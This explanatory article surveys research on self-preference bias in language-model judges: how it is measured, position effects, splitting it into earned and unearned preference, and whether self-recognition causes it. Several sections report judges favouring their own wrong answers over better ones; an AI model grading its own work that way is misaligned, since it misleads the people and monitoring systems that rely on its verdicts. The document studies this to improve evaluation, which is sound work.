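# Self-preference bias when language models judge their own outputs

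## How a language model is used as a judge

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a given text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score or compare pieces of work, such as answers to questions, summaries, computer code or research proposals. Often the same model wrote some of that work. Researchers have repeatedly reported that the judge then favours its own model's outputs over those of other models or people, a tendency called self-preference.

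"Self-preference" describes a pattern in a model's verdicts and does not imply a motive. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use "self" to mean only that the same underlying model produced both the text and the verdict. They do not claim that the model has any notion of itself.

People turned to LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive and simple programs can't grade open-ended answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects. Six chat models answered the questions, and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed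 with the humans on 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. Those figures exclude ties, and the study counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 66% of votes, and the humans agreed with each other on 63%.

The practice has since spread well beyond chatbots. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on correcting model rankings, describes comparison by LLM judges as a standard way to evaluate language models. Developers also use such verdicts for training, as in reward modelling, where one model learns from another's scores. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) lists guardrails and monitoring among the systems that a biased judge could contaminate. Programmers have models review code, and researchers have them review papers. Safety tests also rely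 on LLM judges. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of models that turn broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 100 how well each response accords with human values.

### The prompt, the verdict and the score

A language model used as a judge works from a prompt, which contains all the instructions and text it is given. The MT-Bench prompt for comparing two answers includes instructions to act as an impartial judge, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. The question and the two answers follow. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a letter for the better answer, or a third letter for a tie. Panickssery and colleagues used a much simpler prompt for news summaries. It contains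 the article, two numbered summaries, a question about which one the model prefers, and an instruction to reply with only the number. It doesn't mention that the model wrote one of the summaries.

Both of these use pairwise comparison. The other main format is single scoring, in which the judge sees one answer and scores it, from 1 to 10 in MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. With 6 models there are 15 pairs per question, and with 60 there are 1,770. They also note that single scoring, which needs only one call per answer, can miss small differences, and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

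Either format can include a reference answer for the judge to check against, which helps a good deal on questions with a right answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the plain prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 runs. It failed in 6 runs when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a solution it had produced beforehand in a separate call. GPT-4 correctly solved some of the problems it had misjudged when asked them directly, so the answers it was judging had evidently misled it.

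Researchers can often get a finer measurement than the verdict alone by using the probabilities behind it. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could produce. Suppose that, at the point where the verdict belongs, a judge gives a probability of 0.60 to "1" and 0.30 to "2", with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens. Panickssery and colleagues divide 0.60 by the sum of the two to get 0.67, which they treat as the judge's confidence in the first summary. They average the judge's confidence in its own summaries over a whole dataset to get its self-preference score. A score of 0.5 means the judge has no overall preference.

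Single scores work in a similar way. The researcher multiplies each possible rating by its probability and adds the results. In an example from *Semantic Containment*, a judge that puts 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" yields a score of 34, although its most probable single answer is 30. Panickssery and colleagues apply the same rule to ratings from one to five, then turn two separate ratings into a pairwise figure by dividing the judge's rating of its own text by the sum of both. If a judge rates its own summary 4 and a rival's 3, the figure is 4/7, or about 0.57.

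Some studies don't use the judge's probabilities. If the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, the verdict's probabilities depend on that explanation, and a single run may be unrepresentative. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate each item three times. Each time, the model gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 7 on four criteria, with a brief justification.

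### Why each pair appears in both orders

A judge's choice can depend on a text's position in the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues presented each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often the verdict reversed, meaning that the model chose the same position both times and therefore a different summary. GPT-4 reversed on 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 58%, and Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model) on 89%. These figures are averages over two collections of news articles and two questions: which summary is better and which one the model wrote. On the quality question alone, GPT-4 reversed less often, on 23% of pairs from one collection and 9% from the other. Llama 2 reversed on nearly every pair in the second collection, so its verdicts alone gave almost no information about those summaries.

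Order bias can look like self-preference. If an experimenter always put the judge's own text first, a judge that favoured the first position would appear to favour itself. The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the results, which roughly cancels the effect of position. For example, if the judge gives its own summary 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, declaring a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders.

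Reversed verdicts may be worth keeping. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark in which LLM judges compare research ideas, a verdict that flips marks a comparison the judge cannot resolve, and the paper reports those cases separately because averaging would hide them. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports that reading. Its judges compared texts that teachers had already compared for how easy students would find them, and order bias appeared mostly on close pairs. The order test in MT-Bench was so hard for the same reason, since both answers in each pair came from GPT-3.5 and even people could not always tell them apart. GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap in 65% of those pairs, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%.

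*OSCAR* includes a calculation in which a strong position effect makes a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is, even after the experimenter averages over both orders. When position has already made the judge nearly certain, quality can change its judgment only slightly.

Newer models' verdicts still change with the order of the answers, though the size of the effect depends on the measure. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured net lean, which is how far the first answer's share of wins departs from one half. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a net lean near zero can still give unstable verdicts, because reversals towards the first position and towards the second cancel out. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot answers containing advertisements and measured how often a judge failed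 to pick the same answer after the order was swapped. This happened 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for the most consistent judge.

The same model's lean can also look quite different from one task to the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net lean of only 0.041 in *Reliability without Validity*. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on news summaries and found 908 comparisons in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. In 794 of these it chose the second summary both times, and in one it chose the first both times.

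It seems, then, that a judge's consistency has to be checked on the task at hand, which normally means running every comparison twice. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) offers a possible shortcut. For all four judges in the study, a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations from the first pass was better than a baseline without them at predicting which verdicts would flip.

### In what sense judge and author are the same

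When a study reports that GPT-4 graded its own summary, the judge and the author have the same weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how a model responds to a prompt. Ordinary use does not change them. The model wrote and graded the summary in separate runs with different prompts, and only the text of the summary passed from the first run to the second. Unlike a person marking their own essay, the model had no memory of writing it.

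Experimenters insist on this separation. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists "memorylessness" among its requirements, meaning that no judgment may rely on an earlier one. Some assistants now keep notes between conversations, but these reach the model as more text in the prompt, and the standard judging set-up does not include them.

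Studies in this literature usually use separate calls to one model to produce the work and to judge it. "Its own work" means something different when both happen in one conversation, because the prompt then contains the earlier exchange, with the work marked as the model's own previous turn. For example, a coding assistant may write a change and then have to say, in the same session, whether it is safe. The prompt then includes the change and any reasons the assistant gave while writing it.

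A judge may also have different weights from the model it evaluates but belong to the same family, a group of models from one developer that share training data or methods. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of ways in which evaluation by LLMs goes wrong, describes self-preference within families and warns that GPT-4 may favour systems built on GPT-4 even where human assessors see no meaningful difference in quality. It advises evaluators to reserve one family for judging only, or to use a panel of judges and drop the vote of any judge related to the system under test. *OSCAR* estimates the effect of a candidate coming from the judge's own family separately from the effects of position and length.

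When a model judges its own output in a separate call, it receives only the text, so any bias must come from something in the text. When it judges in the same conversation, the bias could instead come from the record that it wrote the output. When the judge is a different model from the same family, similar training might be enough to cause a bias. A result for one of these cases therefore does not establish the same result for the others.

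### The first reports, in 2023

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues asked whether LLM judges favour their own answers, which they called "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They compared each model's win rate under LLM judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they "cannot determine" from so little data whether the bias exists. They added that a controlled study would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

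In September, Koo and colleagues reported a much larger figure. They had 16 models judge one another's answers to 50 questions, with the models' names hidden. GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 78% of comparisons, where random choice would give 24%. When the prompt showed the real model names, the figure dropped to 6%. Koo and colleagues acknowledged that strong models may simply write better answers. However, they also scored the answers by their similarity to reference answers and found nearly equal quality across models, although such automatic scores measure quality only roughly.

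The low scores in that study can also be misleading. Baize, a small open model, preferred its own answer only 2% of the time. But in 95% of pairs it chose whichever answer came second in both orders of presentation, so it could hardly have picked its own answer consistently.

*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) tested evaluators that score a summary by the probability the model assigns to it, token by token, given the article, instead of prompting the model for a verdict. All 20 evaluators, built on six model families, gave inflated scores to summaries written by their own model. The effect was stronger when the evaluator and the model that wrote the summary matched in size and additional training. Evaluators built on Google's T5 models also scored summaries by other T5 models higher than the other evaluators did. A model tends to write text to which it assigns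 high probability, so scoring by probability favours the model's own text almost by construction.

GPT-4 was among the strongest models of 2023, so a fair judge would also have picked its answers often. Later studies examined whether apparent self-preference had explanations other than bias. Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues, and attributed on average 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty on questions it finds hard. Chae and colleagues found that seven of their ten judges rated their own work higher on average. The overall effect disappeared after they adjusted for the quality of the work and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

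## Self-preference, and how to tell it from a correct verdict

Self-preference is not necessarily a fault, because the judge's own answer may be better. Panickssery and colleagues call it a bias only when a model rates its own text higher while human annotators consider the texts equally good. Researchers therefore need an independent estimate of the texts' quality to detect the bias. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from the different ways of making that estimate.

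### The raw rate

The simplest measure of self-preference is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own model's output, but this share doesn't show whether the picks were correct. Suppose a judge picks its own answer on 90 of 100 questions. If its answers were better on 90 questions, it may have judged perfectly. If they were better on only 70, at least 20 of those picks were wrong.

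The raw rate at which a model prefers its own answers can be a misleading measure of bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the eight judges together also ranked its answers first by a wide margin, so the high rate doesn't by itself show extreme bias. Qwen 3.8 27B's answers were the weakest of the eight, and it ranked them somewhat higher than the other judges did. It still placed them above only 18.8% of the competing ones, a rate that on its own would suggest it was unbiased or even harsh on itself.

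Chae and colleagues had models score story elements blind. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap in its own favour, but it also got some of the highest marks from nearly every other judge.

### Two judges, one pair of texts

Panickssery and colleagues tested for self-preference without human verdicts. Two models judge the same pairs of texts, with one text in each pair written by each model. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average confidence of 0.70. If GPT-3.5 agreed, it would give its own summaries 0.30, and the two figures would sum to 1. If it gives them 0.45, the sum is 1.15, and each model rates its own summaries higher than the other model does. In the study, the sum exceeded 1 for every pair of models.

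Both judges see the same texts, so a difference in quality alone cannot produce the excess, but poor judging can. If a strong model writes the better text 90% of the time and judges well, it gives itself about 0.90. If its weaker rival can't tell the texts apart, the rival gives each text 0.50. The sum is then 1.40, although neither judge favors its own work. This is plausible, since one of the three models was Llama 2, whose verdicts mostly followed the order of the texts.

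Ansari and colleagues use a version of this comparison with eight judges. For each answer, they take the average rank from the seven outside judges and subtract the rank from the model that wrote it. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places closer to the top than the others did. All eight showed the effect, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Guessing is unlikely to explain this, because even Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer below most of the others, which a judge ranking at random would not do.

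However, some of each judge's figure may come from the other judges favouring themselves, because an outside judge that moves its own answer up the list can push another answer down by one place. That could explain part of a figure like 0.65, but not a figure of nearly three places. The method also can't show which judge is right, and the blinded review by physicians that might settle this is incomplete.

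Ranks are safer than scores for detecting self-preference, because comparing raw scores across judges mixes bias with how severely each judge scores. The judges ranked the answers and also scored each one from 0 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It may score all answers severely.

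### Comparison with an outside verdict

Another approach is to get a gold label, an outside verdict on which output is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took its gold labels from a panel of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none from the families under test. Its DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives the same answers.

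One of their results shows how subtracting the panel's rate can identify which judge favors itself. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, and Llama preferred its own 50.0% of the time. These figures sum to slightly more than 100%, so the two-judge test would report a small self-preference without showing which model was responsible. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers and Llama had overrated its own.

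The reasoning behind the score is as follows. Suppose the judge adds a bonus, b, to the true quality of its own answer, and let δ be the true difference in quality between its answer and the rival's. The judge then picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. A fair judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average of the difference:

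DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The same bonus therefore produces different scores against different rivals. With b = 0.5, a judge choosing between two equally good answers picks its own 62% of the time instead of 50%, so the score is 0.12. If its own answer is much better, with δ = 3, the probability rises only from 95% to 97%, and the score is 0.02. Two judges' scores are comparable only if the judges faced similar rivals.

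Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models had lower self-preference scores, and their paper recommends using larger models as judges. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7% and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1%. To check the panel, human annotators compared answers from two Llama models to 100 instructions. The humans preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time and the panel preferred it 66% of the time. They agreed on 74 of the 100 items, whereas two raters choosing independently at those rates would agree on about 54, so the panel clearly tracks human opinion, though imperfectly.

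*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings as the outside standard. Three trained annotators rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models. A regression predicted each LLM judge's score from the human score, the judge's general severity, and a bonus if the answer was the judge's own. In the paper's illustration, a judge's score rises by 0.8 for each point of human score, and its own answers get a bonus of 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, one from the judge and one from another model, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. The estimated bonus was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and negative for Llama 3 8B.

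The human scores are noisy too. All three annotators gave the same mark 81% of the time, but nearly all the answers got high marks, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.28. This noise can distort the result, because a regression on an imprecise quality score corrects too little for quality. Part of a better model's real advantage then shows up as a bonus. This effect might partly explain the positive bonus for GPT-4o and the negative one for Llama 3 8B.

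Another method is to compare only answers of about equal quality, which leaves little need to correct for quality differences. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 0 to 10 and treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They counted how often a judge picked its own answer in these pairs and subtracted a baseline from pairs that did not include its answers. They excluded judges that failed to pick the better answer in at least 80% of clearly unequal pairs, because a judge that guesses would otherwise appear neutral. Among the 20 models tested, more capable ones were often no fairer, and several that were good at recognising quality still clearly favoured their own answers.

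The margin of 0.25 is tight, given that the two scoring models differed by 0.54 on average when they marked the same answer, though averaging their marks reduces the noise. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult set of answers into groups of equal quality, and they matched the automatic sorting on 79.8% of pairs. "Equal quality" is a fair approximation, but in some pairs one answer will have been better.

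### Questions with a checkable answer

No panel is needed for tasks where an answer key or a test program can determine which answers are right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of such tasks, covering mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged their own answers against those of the same seven other models. To measure correctness, the study used only pairs in which exactly one answer was right, because otherwise neither answer is definitely better.

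Models that did better on a task were also better judges of it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three sets. They also picked their own answers more often, and these choices were mostly correct. When the largest Qwen model picked its own answer in such a pair on MATH500, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

Overall, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer 55% of the time on MATH500 and 52% of the time on MMLU. When it was wrong and the other model was right, it still picked its own answer 86% and 73% of the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues call this "harmful" self-preference, and it was generally stronger in the more capable models.

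The 97% and the 86% are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a model is right and its rival wrong in 95 pairs, and the reverse holds in 5. If the model picks its own answer in all 95 pairs where it is right and in 4 of the 5 where it is wrong, 96% of its picks for itself are correct, but it has still favoured itself in 80% of the pairs where it was wrong.

This appears to conflict with *Beyond the Surface*, where larger judges looked fairer, but the next argument, from Roytburg and colleagues, largely resolves the conflict.

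### Splitting the bias into two parts

Roytburg and colleagues start from three quantities. Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better according to the gold label. It measures the model's ability to write good answers rather than to judge them. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better. ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the same probability when its own answer is worse, and it corresponds to what Chen, Wei and colleagues call harmful.

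The judge's total rate of picking itself, SP, comes from both kinds of case:

SP = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP

A perfect judge would pick itself exactly as often as it deserved to, at a rate of Acc. The bias is the departure from that rate:

Bias = SP − Acc

Substituting the first line into the second and collecting the terms in Acc gives:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The left-hand term, unearned credit, is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse, multiplied by how often the judge picked it in those cases. The right-hand term, unrecognised merit, is the share in which the judge's answer was better, multiplied by how often the judge did not pick it in those cases.

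Suppose a judge has an LSP of 0.90 and an ILSP of 0.40, and its own answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons. It picks its own answer in 54 of the 60 cases where it should and in 16 of the 40 where it shouldn't, or 70 in all. The bias is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The formula gives the same result, since unearned credit is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 and unrecognised merit is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, a difference of 0.10.

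The two parts can cancel out. If the same judge had picked its own answer in only 44 of the 60 cases where that answer was better, it would have picked its own answers 60 times in all and its bias would be zero, even though it would still have preferred its own worse answer 16 times.

The formula also explains the two findings about size. Consider a judge that guesses, so that both LSP and ILSP are 0.50, and whose own answers win only 8% of the time. Its bias is 0.92 × 0.50 − 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.42, close to the 41.7% that Chen, Wang and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Roytburg and colleagues re-analysed that model on the same data and found an ILSP of 49.8%, close to chance. Its bias score was high because it wrote poor answers and could not tell good answers from bad. A large model writes better answers, so the weight on its ILSP is small and its total bias can be near zero even if it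 nearly always prefers its own answer when that answer is worse.

### Another model's wrong answer as the control

An ILSP of 0.40 still does not establish that the judge favors its own answers. A model often can't judge a question well if it answered that question wrongly, so it will pick a fair number of wrong answers whoever wrote them. The test for self-preference is whether it picks its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

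Roytburg and colleagues measure this directly. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15. The judge answered 12, a rival answered 15, and a third model answered 18. The judge compares its own 12 with the rival's 15, then compares the 18 with the same 15. The 18 serves as a proxy for the judge's answer because it is also wrong where the rival is right, but the judge did not write it. The excess for that question is the judge's probability of picking its own answer minus its probability of picking the proxy, averaged over proxies if there are several. A statistical test then checks whether the average excess over all such questions is above zero.

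In the worked example, the judge picks its own wrong answer in 16 of 40 cases, an ILSP of 0.40. Suppose it picks other models' equally wrong answers at a rate of 0.35. Then it would have made 14 of the 16 picks whoever wrote the answer, and only two, or 0.05 of the ILSP, would be due to the answer being its own.

### What survived in four re-run studies

The re-run covered 16 models, 9 datasets and 37,448 queries. It included the experiments by both Chen teams and by Panickssery and colleagues, and one in which Mahbub and Feng reworded answers to disguise who wrote them.

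The 89.6% figure is described differently in the paper and in its lay summary for the ICML conference. In the paper, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty, and according to the abstract, 51% of the initial findings remain statistically significant. In the lay summary, they write that the signature of true self-preference is "absent in 89.6% of reported instances". That can't be right if about half the findings remain significant. In the full results, 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset keep a significant excess.

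The 89.6% is the average percentage drop across the 50 results outside news summarisation. For example, Qwen2.5-32B picked its own worse answers on AlpacaEval 22.3% of the time, and an excess of 11.9 points remained after the control, a drop of 47%. Where the excess was negative, the drop counts as more than 100%, which raises the average a little; capping those drops at 100% would lower it to about 85%. The large average drop is also less surprising because a judge that guesses at random has an ILSP of 50%, all of which the control removes.

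The remainder is not negligible, and for some judges it is large. On AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B picked its own answer 43.5% of the time when that answer was worse, and its remaining excess was 22.9 points. The table gives the results, in percentages or percentage points, for the two sets of questions on which the same eleven judges differ most.

| Judge | MMLU: picks its own wrong answer | MMLU: excess over other models' wrong answers | MATH500: picks its own wrong answer | MATH500: excess over other models' wrong answers |
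|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 2.8 | 48.1 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 10.3 | 49.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0 | 12.9 | 35.7 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 | 17.1 | 49.1 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 19.3 | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7 | −12.6 | 30.6 | −5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5 | 0.3 | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.8 | 7.3 | 28.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 23.3 | 21.4 | −3.8 |
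| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9 | −5.9 | 40.8 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 43.2 | 0.9 | 42.7 | 1.4 |

On the knowledge questions, seven of the eleven judges still have a significant excess. It grows with each increase in model size in the Qwen series, and the Llama models show a similar pattern. On AlpacaEval, the excess is also greater for larger Qwen models. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the three smallest Qwen models had none, while the 14B model had 9.2 points and the 32B model had 11.9.

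On mathematics, no Llama model shows unearned self-preference at any size, and only the two largest Qwen models show a significant amount. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-32B shows almost none, although the next smaller and next larger models show it. Unearned self-preference therefore seems to grow with model size in the Qwen series, with exceptions, and the evidence for other families is patchier. Gemma-2-9B, one of the smaller judges, showed the most of any judge on AlpacaEval and none on the checkable tasks.

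Large models also make few mistakes, so their figures come from few cases. The sample for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 is 20, compared with 144 for Llama-3.2-3B. In the re-run, this Qwen model picked its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, while Chen, Wei and colleagues had reported 86%. They counted final verdicts, whereas the re-run averages the probabilities behind them, which may explain some of the difference.

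News summaries showed the largest effect in the other direction. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own losing summaries about half the time, but picked other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 points more often. This looks like a bias against themselves in the task that first made self-preference well known, but for GPT-4 it may instead reflect differences in quality. Its proxies included DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, which came out well after it. A summary by one of them may have lost to the rival only narrowly where GPT-4's lost badly, and a judge would then be right to prefer it to GPT-4's.

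Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues also tested this remedy with the control in place and found the benefit inconsistent. With reasoning, the excess for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500 rose from −2.8 points to 18.4, while the excess for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU fell from 10.3 to −4.8.

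### How far to trust the controls

The weak point of the proxy method is that two wrong answers may not be equally wrong, and the proxy's mistake may be more obvious than the judge's own. A subtler problem arises on questions with a definite answer. A model that got 12 when answering a problem may well get 12 again when judging it, and then pick whichever answer gives 12. It would favour its own wrong answer over another model's 18 because it made the same mistake again, regardless of who wrote the answer.

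Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by keeping only proxies that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, the excess for Qwen2.5-32B barely changed, from 11.6 points to 11.8. For Qwen2.5-72B it fell from 12.8 to 7.9, and for Llama-3.3-70B it rose from 4.4 to 13.5. A repeated mistake therefore doesn't explain the whole excess. When they instead kept only the two models closest to the judge in overall ability, the excess for Qwen2.5-32B dropped to 3.9. The paper describes the alternative strategies as consistent with its main one. That is broadly true of the direction of the results, but the size of a judge's excess evidently depends a good deal on which wrong answers its own are compared with.

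Other checks were more reassuring. Judges and their proxies had similar win rates, with a correlation of 0.85, so the proxies were not much stronger or weaker than the judges overall. Leaving out proxies from the judge's own developer made little difference. The judge's uncertainty, measured by how evenly it split its probability between the two answers, also had a correlation of 0.85 between the two settings.

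Where no answer key exists, the whole calculation depends on gold labels that other models produced. The three models on the panel agreed only moderately, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.60 and 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the panel shares a judge's preferences, it will confirm the judge's picks and the bias will look too small, while a panel with different preferences will make legitimate disagreement look like bias. For the news summaries, the gold labels came from GPT-5.2 and the judges under test were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all developed by OpenAI.

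This matters most for open-ended work, where self-preference may also be stronger. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined judges that graded answers to health questions against a checklist, and found comparatively little bias on items that were easier to verify, such as whether the answer followed an instruction. If that holds generally, the bias is largest in the tasks with the least reliable gold labels.

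Even an accurate measure of excess self-preference doesn't reveal its cause. A judge may favour its own wrong answer because it recognises the answer as its own, or because the way the answer is written persuades it. Judges can also favour models from their own family when none of their own answers are being compared. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) sets out to measure this kind of bias.

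## Self-recognition, and whether it causes self-preference

One possible cause of unearned self-preference is self-recognition, a model's ability to tell text it generated from text by other models or people. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model two texts and asking which one it wrote, or one text and asking whether it wrote it. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of cognitive abilities in language models, calls the task "amnesic authorship attribution". A judge in a separate call has no memory of writing the text, so it has only the text to go by.

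A model can recognise its own outputs without preferring them, or the reverse. One model might pick its own summaries as the better ones because it favours short sentences, yet do no better than chance when asked which summaries it wrote. Another might identify its own summaries nearly every time and still grade them fairly. Panickssery and colleagues claimed in 2024 that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. For this to be true, judges must be able to recognise their text, and their verdicts must change when recognition changes and everything else stays the same.

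### The news-summary study

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles each from XSUM, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail, which pairs articles with three or four short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised every article. The researchers matched the punctuation and capitalisation of the models' summaries to the human ones, so that formatting would not give away the author. In separate calls, they asked each model which of two summaries it had written and which it preferred. The two prompts are almost the same apart from the question.

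GPT-4 picked out its own summaries from those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and human writers with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored just above 50%, with an average confidence of about 0.51 in the right answer. All three models found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 showed any real ability to recognize its own, and it denied writing almost every summary, including its own. Panickssery and colleagues also mention an earlier test by other researchers, using ten-sentence fables, in which GPT-4 scored below 50% and GPT-3.5 did better, so the ability seems to depend on the task.

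The researchers then changed the models' ability to recognize their own summaries by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 articles to output the number of their own summary, and tested them on the remaining 500. The paper reports accuracy above 90% for both models after the full training. The detailed results support this for GPT-3.5, whose average confidence in the right answer on CNN/DailyMail rose from 0.48 to 0.96. They support it less well for Llama 2, whose averages after the same training lie between 0.45 and 0.79.

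Self-preference rose along with self-recognition. As GPT-3.5's recognition score on CNN/DailyMail went from 0.48 to 0.96, its preference for its own summaries went from 0.43 to 0.97. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other for all the versions of the models, the points lay close to a straight line. Training GPT-3.5 only on CNN/DailyMail also raised its scores on another dataset, XSUM, from 0.54 to 0.76 for recognition and from 0.58 to 0.79 for self-preference.

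### The causal argument, step by step

Fine-tuning on any task might make a model favour itself more. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned models to choose the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one, and others to always answer "1" or answer at random. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as those trained on recognition. The table gives GPT-3.5's self-preference scores after training on CNN/DailyMail, where 0.5 means no preference for its own summaries.

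| Training task | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick own summary | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick more readable | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick longer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick more vowels | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

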